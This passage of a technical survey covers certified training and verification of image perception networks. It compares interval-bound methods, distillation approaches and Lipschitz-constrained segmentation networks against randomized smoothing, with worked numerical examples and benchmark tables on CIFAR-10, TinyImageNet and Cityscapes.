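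The intervals should also match the perturbation in the proof. If brightness shifts every pixel by the same amount, up to ε, the output of an edge filter with weights 1 and −1 doesn't change. Treating the pixels as independent would give the output interval a radius of 2ε and might penalize the filter unnecessarily. An engineer can avoid this in the first layer by computing the radius as ε times the absolute value of the sum of the weights, instead of ε times the sum of their absolute values.

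Pruning whole channels makes sense for convolutional networks, since removing a channel removes its ReLU at every position. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) prunes individual neurons after training with an ℓ1 penalty on the batch normalization scaling factors. In a detector, each factor scales a channel, so the same penalty would identify channels to remove.

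There is little direct evidence of how much these regularizers help perception networks. Xiao, Liu, Shi, Baninajjar and their colleagues measured their gains on classifiers, and Tsay measured them on regression models. The reduced YOLOv2 in the verification competition was trained with an ℓ1 term, but we can't tell from a single network how much the term helped. To measure that, engineers would need to train the same detector with and without each penalty and verify both versions on the same images.

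## Training against the worst-case loss

Regularizers make a network easier to verify, but their penalties do not depend on whether a proof would succeed. Certified training makes the proof part of the loss. On image classifiers, this has worked better than regularizers alone. With the stability loss, Xiao and colleagues certified 94.33% of handwritten digits at an ε of 0.1 and 20.27% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. A recent certified training method from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reaches 98.53% and 35.84%. Its clean accuracy is also higher in both cases, although it uses a larger network and a newer verifier.

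### The training loop

Most methods build on the procedure that Gowal and colleagues developed for classifiers. For a segmentation network, each pixel takes the place of an image:

1. Run the original images through the network and compute the ordinary loss.
2. Propagate intervals for the current ε and compute a lower limit for every margin.
3. Put these limits into the cross-entropy in place of the margins, which gives the worst-case loss.
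4. Update the weights to reduce κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss).
5. Raise ε slightly, lower κ slightly, and repeat with the next batch. Once ε reaches its target, keep training there until the loss settles.
6. Verify the finished network with a stronger tool than the one used in training.

If a pixel has two possible classes, a margin of 3 on the original image and a lower limit of −1, its ordinary loss is 0.05 and its worst-case loss is 1.31. With κ at one half, the mixed loss is 0.68, and the gradient of the worst-case term is about 15 times that of the ordinary term. Training therefore concentrates on this pixel, even though the network already labels it correctly.

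Gowal and colleagues started κ at 1, so that the network first learned the task, and then lowered it to one half. They raised ε from 0, where the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. If the interval widths in the example grow in proportion to ε, the lower limit is 2 at a quarter of the final ε, and the pixel already counts as proved. Each increase in ε then requires only a small correction.

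Starting at the full ε is much harder. The first intervals can be so wide that the quickest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights until the network gives every image the same scores. With ten classes, the loss is then only ln 10, or 2.30, per image, but the network has learned nothing. The starting weights of Shi and colleagues reduce this danger by keeping the average interval width constant from layer to layer. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) criticizes the slow schedule for making training time-consuming.

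The target ε in training can be larger than the ε in the proof. Gowal and colleagues found that this produced robust networks that generalized better.

A network trained on one kind of bound may be easy to verify only with that kind, so Gowal and colleagues checked each test image with an exact solver for up to ten minutes. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that was also inconclusive, they counted the image as a failure.

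Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, reimplemented the leading methods in one library and found two common mistakes with batch normalization. When memory is short, implementations often split a batch into parts and add up the gradients, but some then normalize each part with its own mean and variance. Others change the mean and variance between the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss, so the two losses are computed on different networks. The library computes the statistics once from the whole unaltered batch and uses them throughout. Detectors and segmentation networks are especially prone to the first mistake because they use large images and small batches. The code for *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* is part of a second open-source library, CTRAIN.

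### How interval bounds become tight

Interval bounds on an ordinary network are usually too loose to prove anything, but they work in certified training because the weights adapt to them. For example, if inputs of radius r pass through two affine layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, interval bounds give the outputs a radius of |W₂||W₁|r, while the true radius is |W₂W₁|r. The two are equal if, for each input-output pair, the product of the weights has the same sign along every path.

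Suppose an input reaches an output through two hidden neurons, with path products of 3 and −1. Changing the input by 1 changes the output by 2, but interval arithmetic adds the absolute values and gives 3 + 1 = 4. The tightness, meaning the true width divided by the interval width, is one half. If training makes the second product zero or positive, the tightness rises to 1. The same rule applies to a ReLU network wherever its units are stable, because the network is then linear.

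Mao and colleagues studied this property in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, they showed that training with intervals, unlike training with other bounds, makes the bounds tighter as they pass through the network.

The sign rule also explains why clean accuracy falls. A perception network can detect edges, whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, by computing ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) for neighbouring pixels a and b. If both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the true result is at most 0.2, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.4 because pixel a has one positive and one negative path. A worst-case loss computed from intervals therefore discourages this useful detector. *Certified Training* (2022) describes networks trained with plain IBP as heavily regularized,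 which makes them easy to certify but much less accurate.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds than intervals, so training with it should discourage fewer useful features. CROWN-IBP is a compromise between the two. It bounds every hidden neuron with intervals, then uses linear relaxation only for the final outputs, substituting backwards from the last layer to the image. Repeating this substitution for each class takes a lot of computation, so a later version bounds the loss directly, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes.

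Training with tighter bounds has often produced worse networks, a result researchers call the paradox of certified training. The problem seems to be optimization. *CTBENCH* cites two studies that attribute it to the shape of the loss. One found that the loss is not smooth, and the other found that it is discontinuous and overly sensitive to the weights.

The discontinuity can come from the choice of lower line for an unstable ReLU. If the input lies between −1 and 0.99, the line y ≥ 0 has the smaller error and gives a lower limit of 0. If a tiny change in a weight raises the upper end to 1.01, the line y ≥ x has the smaller error, and the lower limit drops to −1. The verifier can correct the limit for this unit, since a ReLU is never negative, but it also substitutes the line into later layers, where the jump remains. Interval bounds don't jump, because their lower limit is 0 in both cases.

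The worst-case loss is also sensitive to changes in the weights. The upper line has a slope of u / (u − l), and changing an early weight moves l and u for many later units. This changes many slopes at once, and the slopes multiply from layer to layer. As a result, the gradient may describe the loss well only for very small steps.

The paradox does not always hold. In *CTBENCH*, which tuned every method with the same care, CROWN-IBP certified more images than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, CROWN-IBP was ahead by 2.3 points. Researchers have tried to smooth the loss, but the most successful methods still use intervals for training and tighter bounds only for verification.

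### Using intervals more sparingly

Newer methods recover accuracy by relying less on the interval loss. Their training loss is no longer a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low loss is not a proof, and a branch-and-bound verifier has to produce the proofs after training. This works because such a verifier can prove many cases that intervals cannot.

Müller and colleagues proposed SABR in *Certified Training*. SABR runs an attack to find an image with high loss in the perturbation set, then propagates intervals only for a small box around that image, with radius λε, where λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.1 and ε is 8/255, each pixel varies by only ±0.8/255, so the input intervals are a tenth as wide as those for the full perturbation set. The box covers a tiny part of that set, but the attack places it where the network is likely to fail.

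TAPS splits the network in two, using interval bounds for the first part and an adversarial attack on the features for the second. Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and attacks underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

The simplest approach mixes the two losses directly. MTL-IBP uses

loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the attacked image) + α × (interval loss)

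while a related method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins first and then computes the loss. Suppose a two-class example has a margin of 2 under attack and an interval limit of −4, and α is 0.1. The full interval loss is 4.02. MTL-IBP gives 0.52. CC-IBP has a mixed margin of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 and a loss of 0.22.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls such losses expressive. An expressive loss equals the attack loss when α is 0 and the interval loss when α is 1, and rises continuously in between. SABR's loss is also expressive, with the size of its box acting as α.

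The best α is often very small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tested values from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped steeply because the verifier could no longer prove the network's robustness. An engineer has to find this turning point by training networks with several values of α and verifying each one, because the training loss does not show it.

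### Learning from a robust teacher

An adversarially trained network keeps much of its clean accuracy but is hard to verify. Two methods from 2026 use distillation, in which such a network serves as the teacher for a certified one. The teacher and student have the same architecture.

The first, AD-CERT, comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* and replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. On an attacked image, the student is trained to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the original image, so its target margins are finite. If the teacher gives "car" a probability of 0.90 and "truck" 0.05, the student's ideal margin between them is ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. With ordinary cross-entropy, a larger margin always lowers the loss, and larger margins tend to need larger weights, which widen the intervals.

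De Palma's method, CC-Dist, matches the features before the last layer instead of the probabilities. It adds this feature-matching term to the CC-IBP loss and uses the same mixture of attack and intervals for both. Over six runs on TinyImageNet, it raised average clean accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

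The student must train on attacked images for this to work. In a CIFAR-10 test without interval loss, a student trained to match its teacher only on original images correctly classified 30.72% of attacked images, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. When training included attacked images, the student reached 73.62%.

### How accurate certified classifiers are now

The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for image classifiers with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. The figures for CC-Dist are De Palma's averages, those for AD-CERT come from the paper that introduced it, and the rest come from *CTBENCH*.

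| Classifier training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% / – | 91.27% / – | 47.96% / – |
| Adversarial | 88.67% / ≈0 | 78.71% / ≈0 | 46.78% / ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
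| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best methods lose 10 to 12 points of clean accuracy and certify about 65% of images. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist comes within about four points of the ordinary network's clean accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls by at least 36 points, and the newest methods certify hardly more images than plain IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists a better result at 8/255, 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified, for SortNet, a specialized architecture that limits the Lipschitz constant by design.

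Most of this gap is missing accuracy, which only a better network or better training can supply. At 8/255, AD-CERT's network withstood a strong attack on 36.69% of images, and the verifier proved robustness on 35.84%, so a better verifier could add at most 0.85 points. The corresponding figure at 2/255 was 3.3 points.

The zero results for adversarial training come from only ten images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. De Palma checked 500 images and certified 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% for the TinyImageNet teacher. The TinyImageNet figure is not far below the 19.82% for plain IBP, and that teacher's clean accuracy was 47.18%. The first 500 images seem somewhat easier than average, since a CC-Dist student was certified on 32.6% of them and 27.88% of the whole test set. Still, at a very small ε, adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty may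 be a reasonable starting point.

The order of the last two rows is uncertain. AD-CERT retrained CC-Dist with its own teacher and settings, and the retrained network certified 59.80% at 2/255 instead of the 64.43% that De Palma reported.

Accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task. On the ten handwritten digits at an ε of 0.1, AD-CERT reached a clean accuracy of 99.25%, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training. On the 1,000 classes of reduced ImageNet at 1/255, CC-Dist averaged 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy, up from the 15.96% and 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues achieved in 2018. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher scored higher on clean images, at 40.30%. Labelling a pixel as one of ten or twenty classes may be closer in difficulty to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet, but no measurements confirm this.

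### Memory and the number of outputs

A detection or segmentation network needs a bound at every pixel or anchor. Interval arithmetic suits this well because one pass bounds all the outputs together. Linear relaxation works backwards from each margin, and a 128 by 128 image with ten classes has 147,456 of them. Bounding the loss instead of each margin reduces this to one bound per pixel, which still leaves 16,384. CROWN-IBP, which uses linear relaxation, is therefore much less attractive here than for a classifier.

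Even intervals need a lot of memory, because training has to store the values in every layer to compute gradients. A 64-channel layer at 512 by 512 pixels has 16.8 million values, which take 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing two interval limits along with each ordinary value triples this to 201 megabytes. Ten such layers need about 2 gigabytes per image, or 32 gigabytes for a batch of 16. The largest classifier that Gowal and colleagues trained on small images had 230,000 hidden units, compared with about 5.9 million in a standard YOLOv3-tiny.

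Training on crops takes less computation than training on full frames. If the network has a stride of 1 and a receptive field of 21 by 21 pixels, a 128 by 128 crop contains every pixel that 108 by 108 of its outputs depend on, so the bounds on those outputs are the same as they would be on the full frame. This requires a small receptive field, because no output of a network with a receptive field of 318 pixels has all its inputs inside a crop of this size.

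Methods that use an attack search for one image that raises the total loss, but each pixel may have its worst case in a different image, as when one pixel fails under darkening and another under brightening. SABR's single small box may therefore miss the worst case of many pixels. This matters less with small receptive fields, because the attack can alter distant parts of the image independently. An engineer could also aim each attack at a random region or a single object. None of this appears to have been tested on dense outputs.

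### Background, rare classes and box positions

When the loss sums over all pixels or anchors, easy background can outweigh the objects. The reduced YOLOv2 has 845 candidate boxes. Suppose one should contain the object and has a worst-case loss of 3, while the other 844 each have a loss of 0.01. The background loss adds up to 8.44, almost three times the object's. Certified training can reduce this total by pushing all confidence scores down and keeping their intervals narrow, which produces a network that provably detects nothing. Averaging the loss separately over object boxes and background boxes, then adding the two averages, prevents this.

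Rare classes are at risk for a similar reason. *CTBENCH* found that certified classifiers use fewer active units than other classifiers and that networks trained with different methods share many of their mistakes. The errors are therefore not spread at random, and in road scenes they might fall mostly on cyclists or unusual vehicles. Engineers should give rare classes more weight. They should also record clean and certified accuracy for each class throughout the warm-up, because the average may barely move if accuracy on one class collapses as ε rises.

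Box positions need a regression loss, which measures the distance between a predicted number and its target. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) averages the squared errors at the two ends of the output interval and mixes the result with the ordinary loss. Suppose a box offset should be 0.2, the network predicts 0.3, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.6. The squared errors at the ends are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The ordinary squared error is 0.01, so an equal mixture gives 0.055.

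The worst case here is 0.16. The average is always at least half the worst case, but it is not an upper limit on it. Taking the larger of the two end values does give an upper limit. De Palma uses the larger value to match features, and it would work equally well for the four offsets of a box. An engineer could train on the offsets first and add the IoU limit only once the intervals have narrowed, because that limit can get stuck at zero.

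### A certified steering network

The closest driving example with published figures is a regression network. Yang and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network to predict a steering angle from colour images of 66 by 200 pixels. The proof had to cover every image rotation of up to 2 degrees in either direction.

A rotation changes many pixels at once, and pixel intervals for the full range of angles would be too wide to use. Yang and colleagues therefore chose a random angle for each batch and trained on a small range around it. For the proof, they divided the full range into many small parts and bounded the output for each. Their program computed the intervals on a graphics processor, which made it fast enough to run at every training step.

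| Steering network | Average error | Average certified error | Average width of certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Ordinary training with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

For the ordinary networks, the bounds allowed almost any steering angle. Certified training reduced the average certified error to 8.05 degrees, and the resulting network was also more accurate on original images than the first ordinary network. Yang and colleagues attribute this improvement to the interval loss, which helped to prevent overfitting. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by switching off random units during training, gave an even lower error on original images, so a fair estimate is that certified training adds about half a degree of error.

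The network has one output and a rotation has one adjustable value, so the task is much easier than verifying a segmentation map against independent changes to every pixel. The method of small ranges would still suit the brightness changes that Brückner and colleagues used for detectors. If a brightness range of ±0.3 is split into 60 equal parts, a pixel moves at most 0.005 (about 1.3/255) from the middle of each part, which is similar to the smaller perturbations in the classifier table.

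Rotating an image also moves the true box, so a detector's target needs its own interval for each small range of angles. Changes in brightness and contrast do not move the box.

Yang and colleagues also compared certified training with tighter verification. On handwritten digits under combined changes of scale, rotation, contrast and brightness, an earlier verifier with more precise bounds certified 34% of 100 images for an adversarially trained network, taking 155 seconds per image. Their own verifier, which used plain intervals, certified 92.6% of 10,000 images for a network with certified training, taking 0.005 seconds per image. Clean accuracy was 99.3% for the adversarially trained network and 99.1% for the one with certified training.

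### Intervals in deep networks

The error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth. If each layer makes the intervals too wide by a factor of 1.5, the total factor is 17 after seven layers, about 195 after 13 and more than 600 million after 50. Certified training reduces the factor per layer, but deeper networks need it to be closer to 1, which restricts their weights more.

The classifier results above all come from networks with seven layers. *CTBENCH* cites work that recommends making networks wider instead of deeper for interval training. For a detector, that favours a shallow backbone with many channels. Alternatively, TAPS could be used to propagate intervals through the backbone only and attack the features for the prediction layers, so the intervals pass through fewer layers.

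Large fully connected layers are a problem even in shallow networks, because the uncertainties of all the inputs to a unit add up. The runway network of Cohen and colleagues has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. For a 256 by 256 image, each unit in the first fully connected layer has 131,072 inputs, compared with 1,152 for a unit in a convolutional prediction layer with 3 by 3 filters over 128 channels.

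### Detectors and segmentation networks trained this way

A literature search found only one detector trained on an interval-based loss, the runway detector of Nirala and Sarkar mentioned earlier. The search did not find its clean and certified scores, so this example shows that the method can work on a detector but not how much it lowers clean accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues found that their ordinary network was unstable when the aircraft was far from the runway. They suggested either certified training, which they left to future work, or a separate safety net. In their measurements at a pixel change of ε = 0.0004, full linear relaxation certified 97.2% of boxes, CROWN-IBP certified 8.3%, and IBP certified none. An interval loss at that ε would have started with no boxes certified, even though the network was robust in nearly every case. Warm-up from a smaller ε is therefore essential.

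The detectors of Brückner and colleagues would allow a direct test of worst-case training. Their verifier already settled every brightness case for the small YOLOv3 with average pooling, so making that network easier to verify would gain nothing. The 22 counterexamples at the largest brightness change can become proofs only if training changes the network's answers. Retraining the same detector on small brightness ranges and verifying it on the same images would show how many of the 22 become proofs and how much mean average precision is lost.

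We found no segmentation network trained on an interval-based loss. Cohen and colleagues quote results for a U-Net, a common segmentation architecture, that locates points on a runway. All its test cases could be verified only when each pixel changed by no more than 0.00000001, and none could be verified when the limit was 0.001, about a quarter of the step between adjacent 8-bit pixel values.

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained certifiable segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They built a limit on the Lipschitz constant into the layers, so training does not need to propagate intervals.

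## Segmentation networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change, and the same limit holds for every image. A network f has the Lipschitz constant L if, for any two images x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The bars stand for the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Once L is known, certifying an image takes only one ordinary forward pass, because the pass gives the scores and L limits how much they can change. Unlike in earlier sections, the perturbation set contains every image whose total change has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

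### Why layer constants multiply

If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, together they can increase it at most sixfold. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. A ReLU has a constant of 1. An affine layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

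Ordinary convolutional networks also have finite Lipschitz constants, but the product of their layers' constants is usually too large to be a useful limit. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of about a million. The product can also overstate the network's true constant. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next matrix does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

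Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Several in a row still form an orthogonal matrix, so the product of their constants is exactly 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm would also give a constant of 1, but most directions could still shrink at every layer, and the gradients would fade with them. *LipSSD* uses a method called Björck iteration to bring all the stretch factors close to 1. Starting from a matrix M, it repeats the update

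M(new) = 1.5 M − 0.5 M Mᵀ M

Each step changes a stretch factor s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a factor of 0.5 grows to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. Training can adjust the original weights freely and pass gradients through these steps.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with two others. The first adds a penalty to the loss to push the weights towards orthogonality, but they end up only approximately orthogonal, so the Lipschitz limit isn't strict. The second uses an optimizer that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training, but no known version works directly on convolution filters.

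Convolutions need special treatment because their full matrices are very large, with one row for every output value of the layer. One method reshapes the small filter into a matrix, makes that matrix orthogonal and applies a correction factor. Another, adaptive orthogonal convolution, composes the filter from smaller pieces and also works for the dilated and transposed convolutions that segmentation networks use.

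*LipSSD* also replaces ReLUs with GroupSort, which sorts the values in small groups. Unlike a ReLU, GroupSort keeps every value, so it preserves the vector's length. But sorting relies on maximums, which linear relaxation bounds loosely. A network designed for a Lipschitz certificate may therefore be a poor choice for a branch-and-bound verifier.

The certificate is valid only if the computed Lipschitz constant is an upper limit. The power method, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that reported 98.42% of handwritten digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius found more counterexamples than that figure allows.

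### Adapting DeepLabV3

Massena and colleagues started from DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network that collects context through parallel dilated convolutions. In their tests on pet photographs, its mean IoU was on average 1.9 points higher than U-Net's and 3.3 points higher than that of FCN, an older design. They made the convolutions orthogonal and changed two other parts of the network.

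The first change is to scale down the output where branches meet. If N branches each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, their sum can have a constant of N, so Massena and colleagues divide the sum by N. Concatenating the branches' outputs can give a constant of √N, so they divide the result by √N.

The second change replaces batch normalization, which can magnify small differences, with batch centering, which only subtracts the mean. A fixed scaling factor in each layer keeps the features at a stable size.

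Massena and colleagues excluded networks with attention because standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies features by weights that depend on those same features, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x × x does (it is 2x). Brau and colleagues describe variants of attention that do have a constant, but they know of no transformer (a network built on attention) certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

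A fixed constant doesn't by itself produce useful certificates, because the margins between scores may be tiny. Training controls them with a temperature τ in the cross-entropy loss:

loss = (1/τ) × cross-entropy(τ × scores)

For a pixel with two classes and a margin of 0.1, the loss at temperature τ falls by sigmoid(−0.1τ) for each unit of extra margin, which is 0.38 at τ = 5 and 0.12 at τ = 20. Training at a low temperature therefore keeps increasing the margins of pixels that are already correct, while training at a high temperature mainly corrects pixels that are wrong or nearly wrong. Massena and colleagues used τ = 20 for their certified Cityscapes network.

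The constrained network took 2.36 times as long to train as the unconstrained one with batches of 30 images, but only 1.09 times as long with batches of 100, because the orthogonalization runs once per weight update regardless of batch size. Engineers can store the final weights after training, so the constraint adds no work when the network runs.

### From pixel margins to a certified image

The certificate starts from the margin m between the two highest scores at a pixel. The cheapest way to close this gap is to lower the higher score by m/2 and raise the other by m/2. That change has an ℓ2 norm of m/√2. Since the output moves at most L times as far as the input, a correctly labelled pixel keeps its label for every change to the image smaller than

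R = m / (√2 × L)

A pixel with a margin of 0.0707 in a network with L = 1 therefore has a radius of 0.05. A pixel that is already misclassified has a radius of 0.

An attacker who wants to flip several pixels has to pay for all of them from one budget. The scores of different pixels are separate entries in the output, so the squares of the required changes add up. A set of pixels can flip together only if

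R₁² + R₂² + … ≤ ε²

Massena and colleagues find the largest possible number of wrong pixels by sorting the radii from smallest to largest and adding up their squares until the budget runs out. This greedy method is optimal because each pixel counts equally, so the attacker should always take the remaining pixel with the smallest radius.

Suppose an image has five pixels and ε is 0.1, which gives a budget of 0.01.

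| Pixel radius | Square | Running total | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.0061 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0125 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0525 | No |

Three of the five pixels count as lost, so the certified pixel accuracy is 40%. Checking each pixel separately would give 20%, because four of the radii are below 0.1.

Unlike the certified pixel accuracy defined earlier, this figure guarantees how many pixels stay correct but not which ones. An attacker could flip the pixel with a radius of 0.08 on its own, and only the pixel with a radius of 0.2 is certain to stay correct.

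The running total also shows how large a change must be to flip a given number of pixels. Flipping a fourth pixel in the example requires an ε of at least √0.0125, or about 0.112. For any smaller change, at least two of the five pixels stay correct.

Measuring accuracy requires true labels, which a car doesn't have on the road. Massena and colleagues therefore also certify stability, which takes the network's own prediction as the reference, as the robustness value of Hashemi and colleagues does. The calculation is the same as for accuracy, except that misclassified pixels keep their radius instead of counting as lost. For example, a vehicle could compute for every frame how large a change would be needed to erase 90% of a region labelled "pedestrian".

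### How small a radius of 0.1 is

In Massena and colleagues' definition, input values run from 0 to 1. A 1024 by 1024 colour image has 3,145,728 of them. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 alters each value by

0.1 / √3,145,728 = 0.000056

That is about 0.014 of one 8-bit grey level. An 8-bit image can only change in whole grey levels, so the budget allows a change of one level in at most 650 of the three million values, or a change of about 25 levels in a single value.

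Raising the brightness of the whole image by one grey level produces an ℓ2 change of 6.96, about 70 times the certified radius. Random sensor noise with a standard deviation of one level produces a change of about the same size. A certificate at 0.1 therefore does not cover slight changes in exposure or ordinary camera noise. It also covers very little of the set in which every pixel may change independently by up to 1/255. An ℓ2 ball contains all changes of up to ε per value only if its radius is at least ε times the square root of the number of values (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020, *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*).

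The same ℓ2 radius allows larger changes per pixel in a smaller image. Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier for 64 by 64 images at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and certified 20.1% of test images. A change of this size, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about a third of a grey level, over 20 times as much as a radius of 0.1 allows in the Cityscapes images. Engineers should therefore convert ℓ2 radii into grey levels before comparing results for different image sizes.

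### Results on street scenes

Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify, a method from Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary network on many noisy copies of an image and gives each pixel the label that wins the vote. If the winning label has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, the vote can't change within a radius of

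R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a σ of 0.2, a radius of 0.1 requires a p of at least 0.69. The method estimates p from a sample, so it can only give a probabilistic guarantee.

SegCertify leaves pixels with unstable votes unlabelled and applies a statistical correction for testing many pixels at once. Massena and colleagues ran it with at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying one or more pixels in an image, and counted unlabelled pixels as errors. The table shows results for 1024 by 1024 Cityscapes images.

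| ε | Method | Forward passes | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz network was about 600 times faster than SegCertify. It came within 1.3 points of SegCertify at the smaller radius but was 7.5 points behind at the larger one. The SegCertify figures are averages over five runs on 100 images, while the Lipschitz figures cover the whole test set.

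SegCertify's accuracy rises sharply with a few more passes because the method corrects for testing a million pixels. At a σ of 0.2 and an ε of 0.1, even a pixel that gets the same label on every pass needs about 57 passes to meet the strictest test, or about 95 if ε is 0.17.

Much of the speed difference comes from software that could be improved. Doubling the passes from 60 to 120 added only about 3 seconds, so most of the minute was not spent running the network. Fischer and colleagues report that their unoptimized code spent about 30 seconds per image on statistical tests. Without all this overhead, 120 passes might take 6 or 7 seconds. That would still be more than 60 times slower than the Lipschitz network, and too slow for a moving car.

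The Lipschitz certificate has no chance of error, but it guarantees only that a certain number of pixels will keep their labels, without identifying which ones. SegCertify identifies the pixels, with a small chance of error.

To test whether smoothing gives tighter bounds or just benefits from a better network, Massena and colleagues applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network, using 128 by 128 pet photographs. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 passes to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound, at which point it was about 2,000 times slower. This suggests that its lead on Cityscapes came mainly from the higher accuracy of the unconstrained network. Smoothing can improve further if time doesn't matter. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can remove noise, raised accuracy by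 an average of 21 points over earlier methods.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Massena and colleagues compared a Lipschitz DeepLabV3 with an unconstrained version on unaltered Cityscapes images:

| Network | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 94.41% | 64.55% |
| Lipschitz, trained for accuracy | 92.07% | 51.80% |

The constraint lowered pixel accuracy by only 2.3 points but mean IoU by 12.8 points. Roads, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene, so they dominate pixel accuracy, while mean IoU weights all classes equally. The constraint therefore probably hurts rare classes most.

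The figures in the table come from a network trained at a high temperature, whose margins were too small to certify anything useful. Massena and colleagues certified a different network and don't report its clean pixel accuracy or mean IoU. Its clean pixel accuracy must be at least 81.80%, but how much performance is lost to certification, beyond the losses in the table, is unknown.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy. At full resolution, Fischer and colleagues' ordinary network had a pixel accuracy of 97% and a mean IoU of 81%. After training with noise and certification at a radius of 0.17, the figures were 88% and 59%. Fischer and colleagues used a different network and larger images than Massena and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

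### Why people lose their certificate first

The certificate is especially weak for small objects such as pedestrians. An attacker can concentrate the entire perturbation on a small region, so the pixels there need much larger radii. Suppose all n pixels in a region have the same radius, and at least half of them must keep their predicted class at ε = 0.1. Each radius must then exceed 0.1/√(n/2). This is 0.00014 for a full 1024 by 1024 image, but 0.011 for a pedestrian of 20 by 8 pixels, about 80 times as large.

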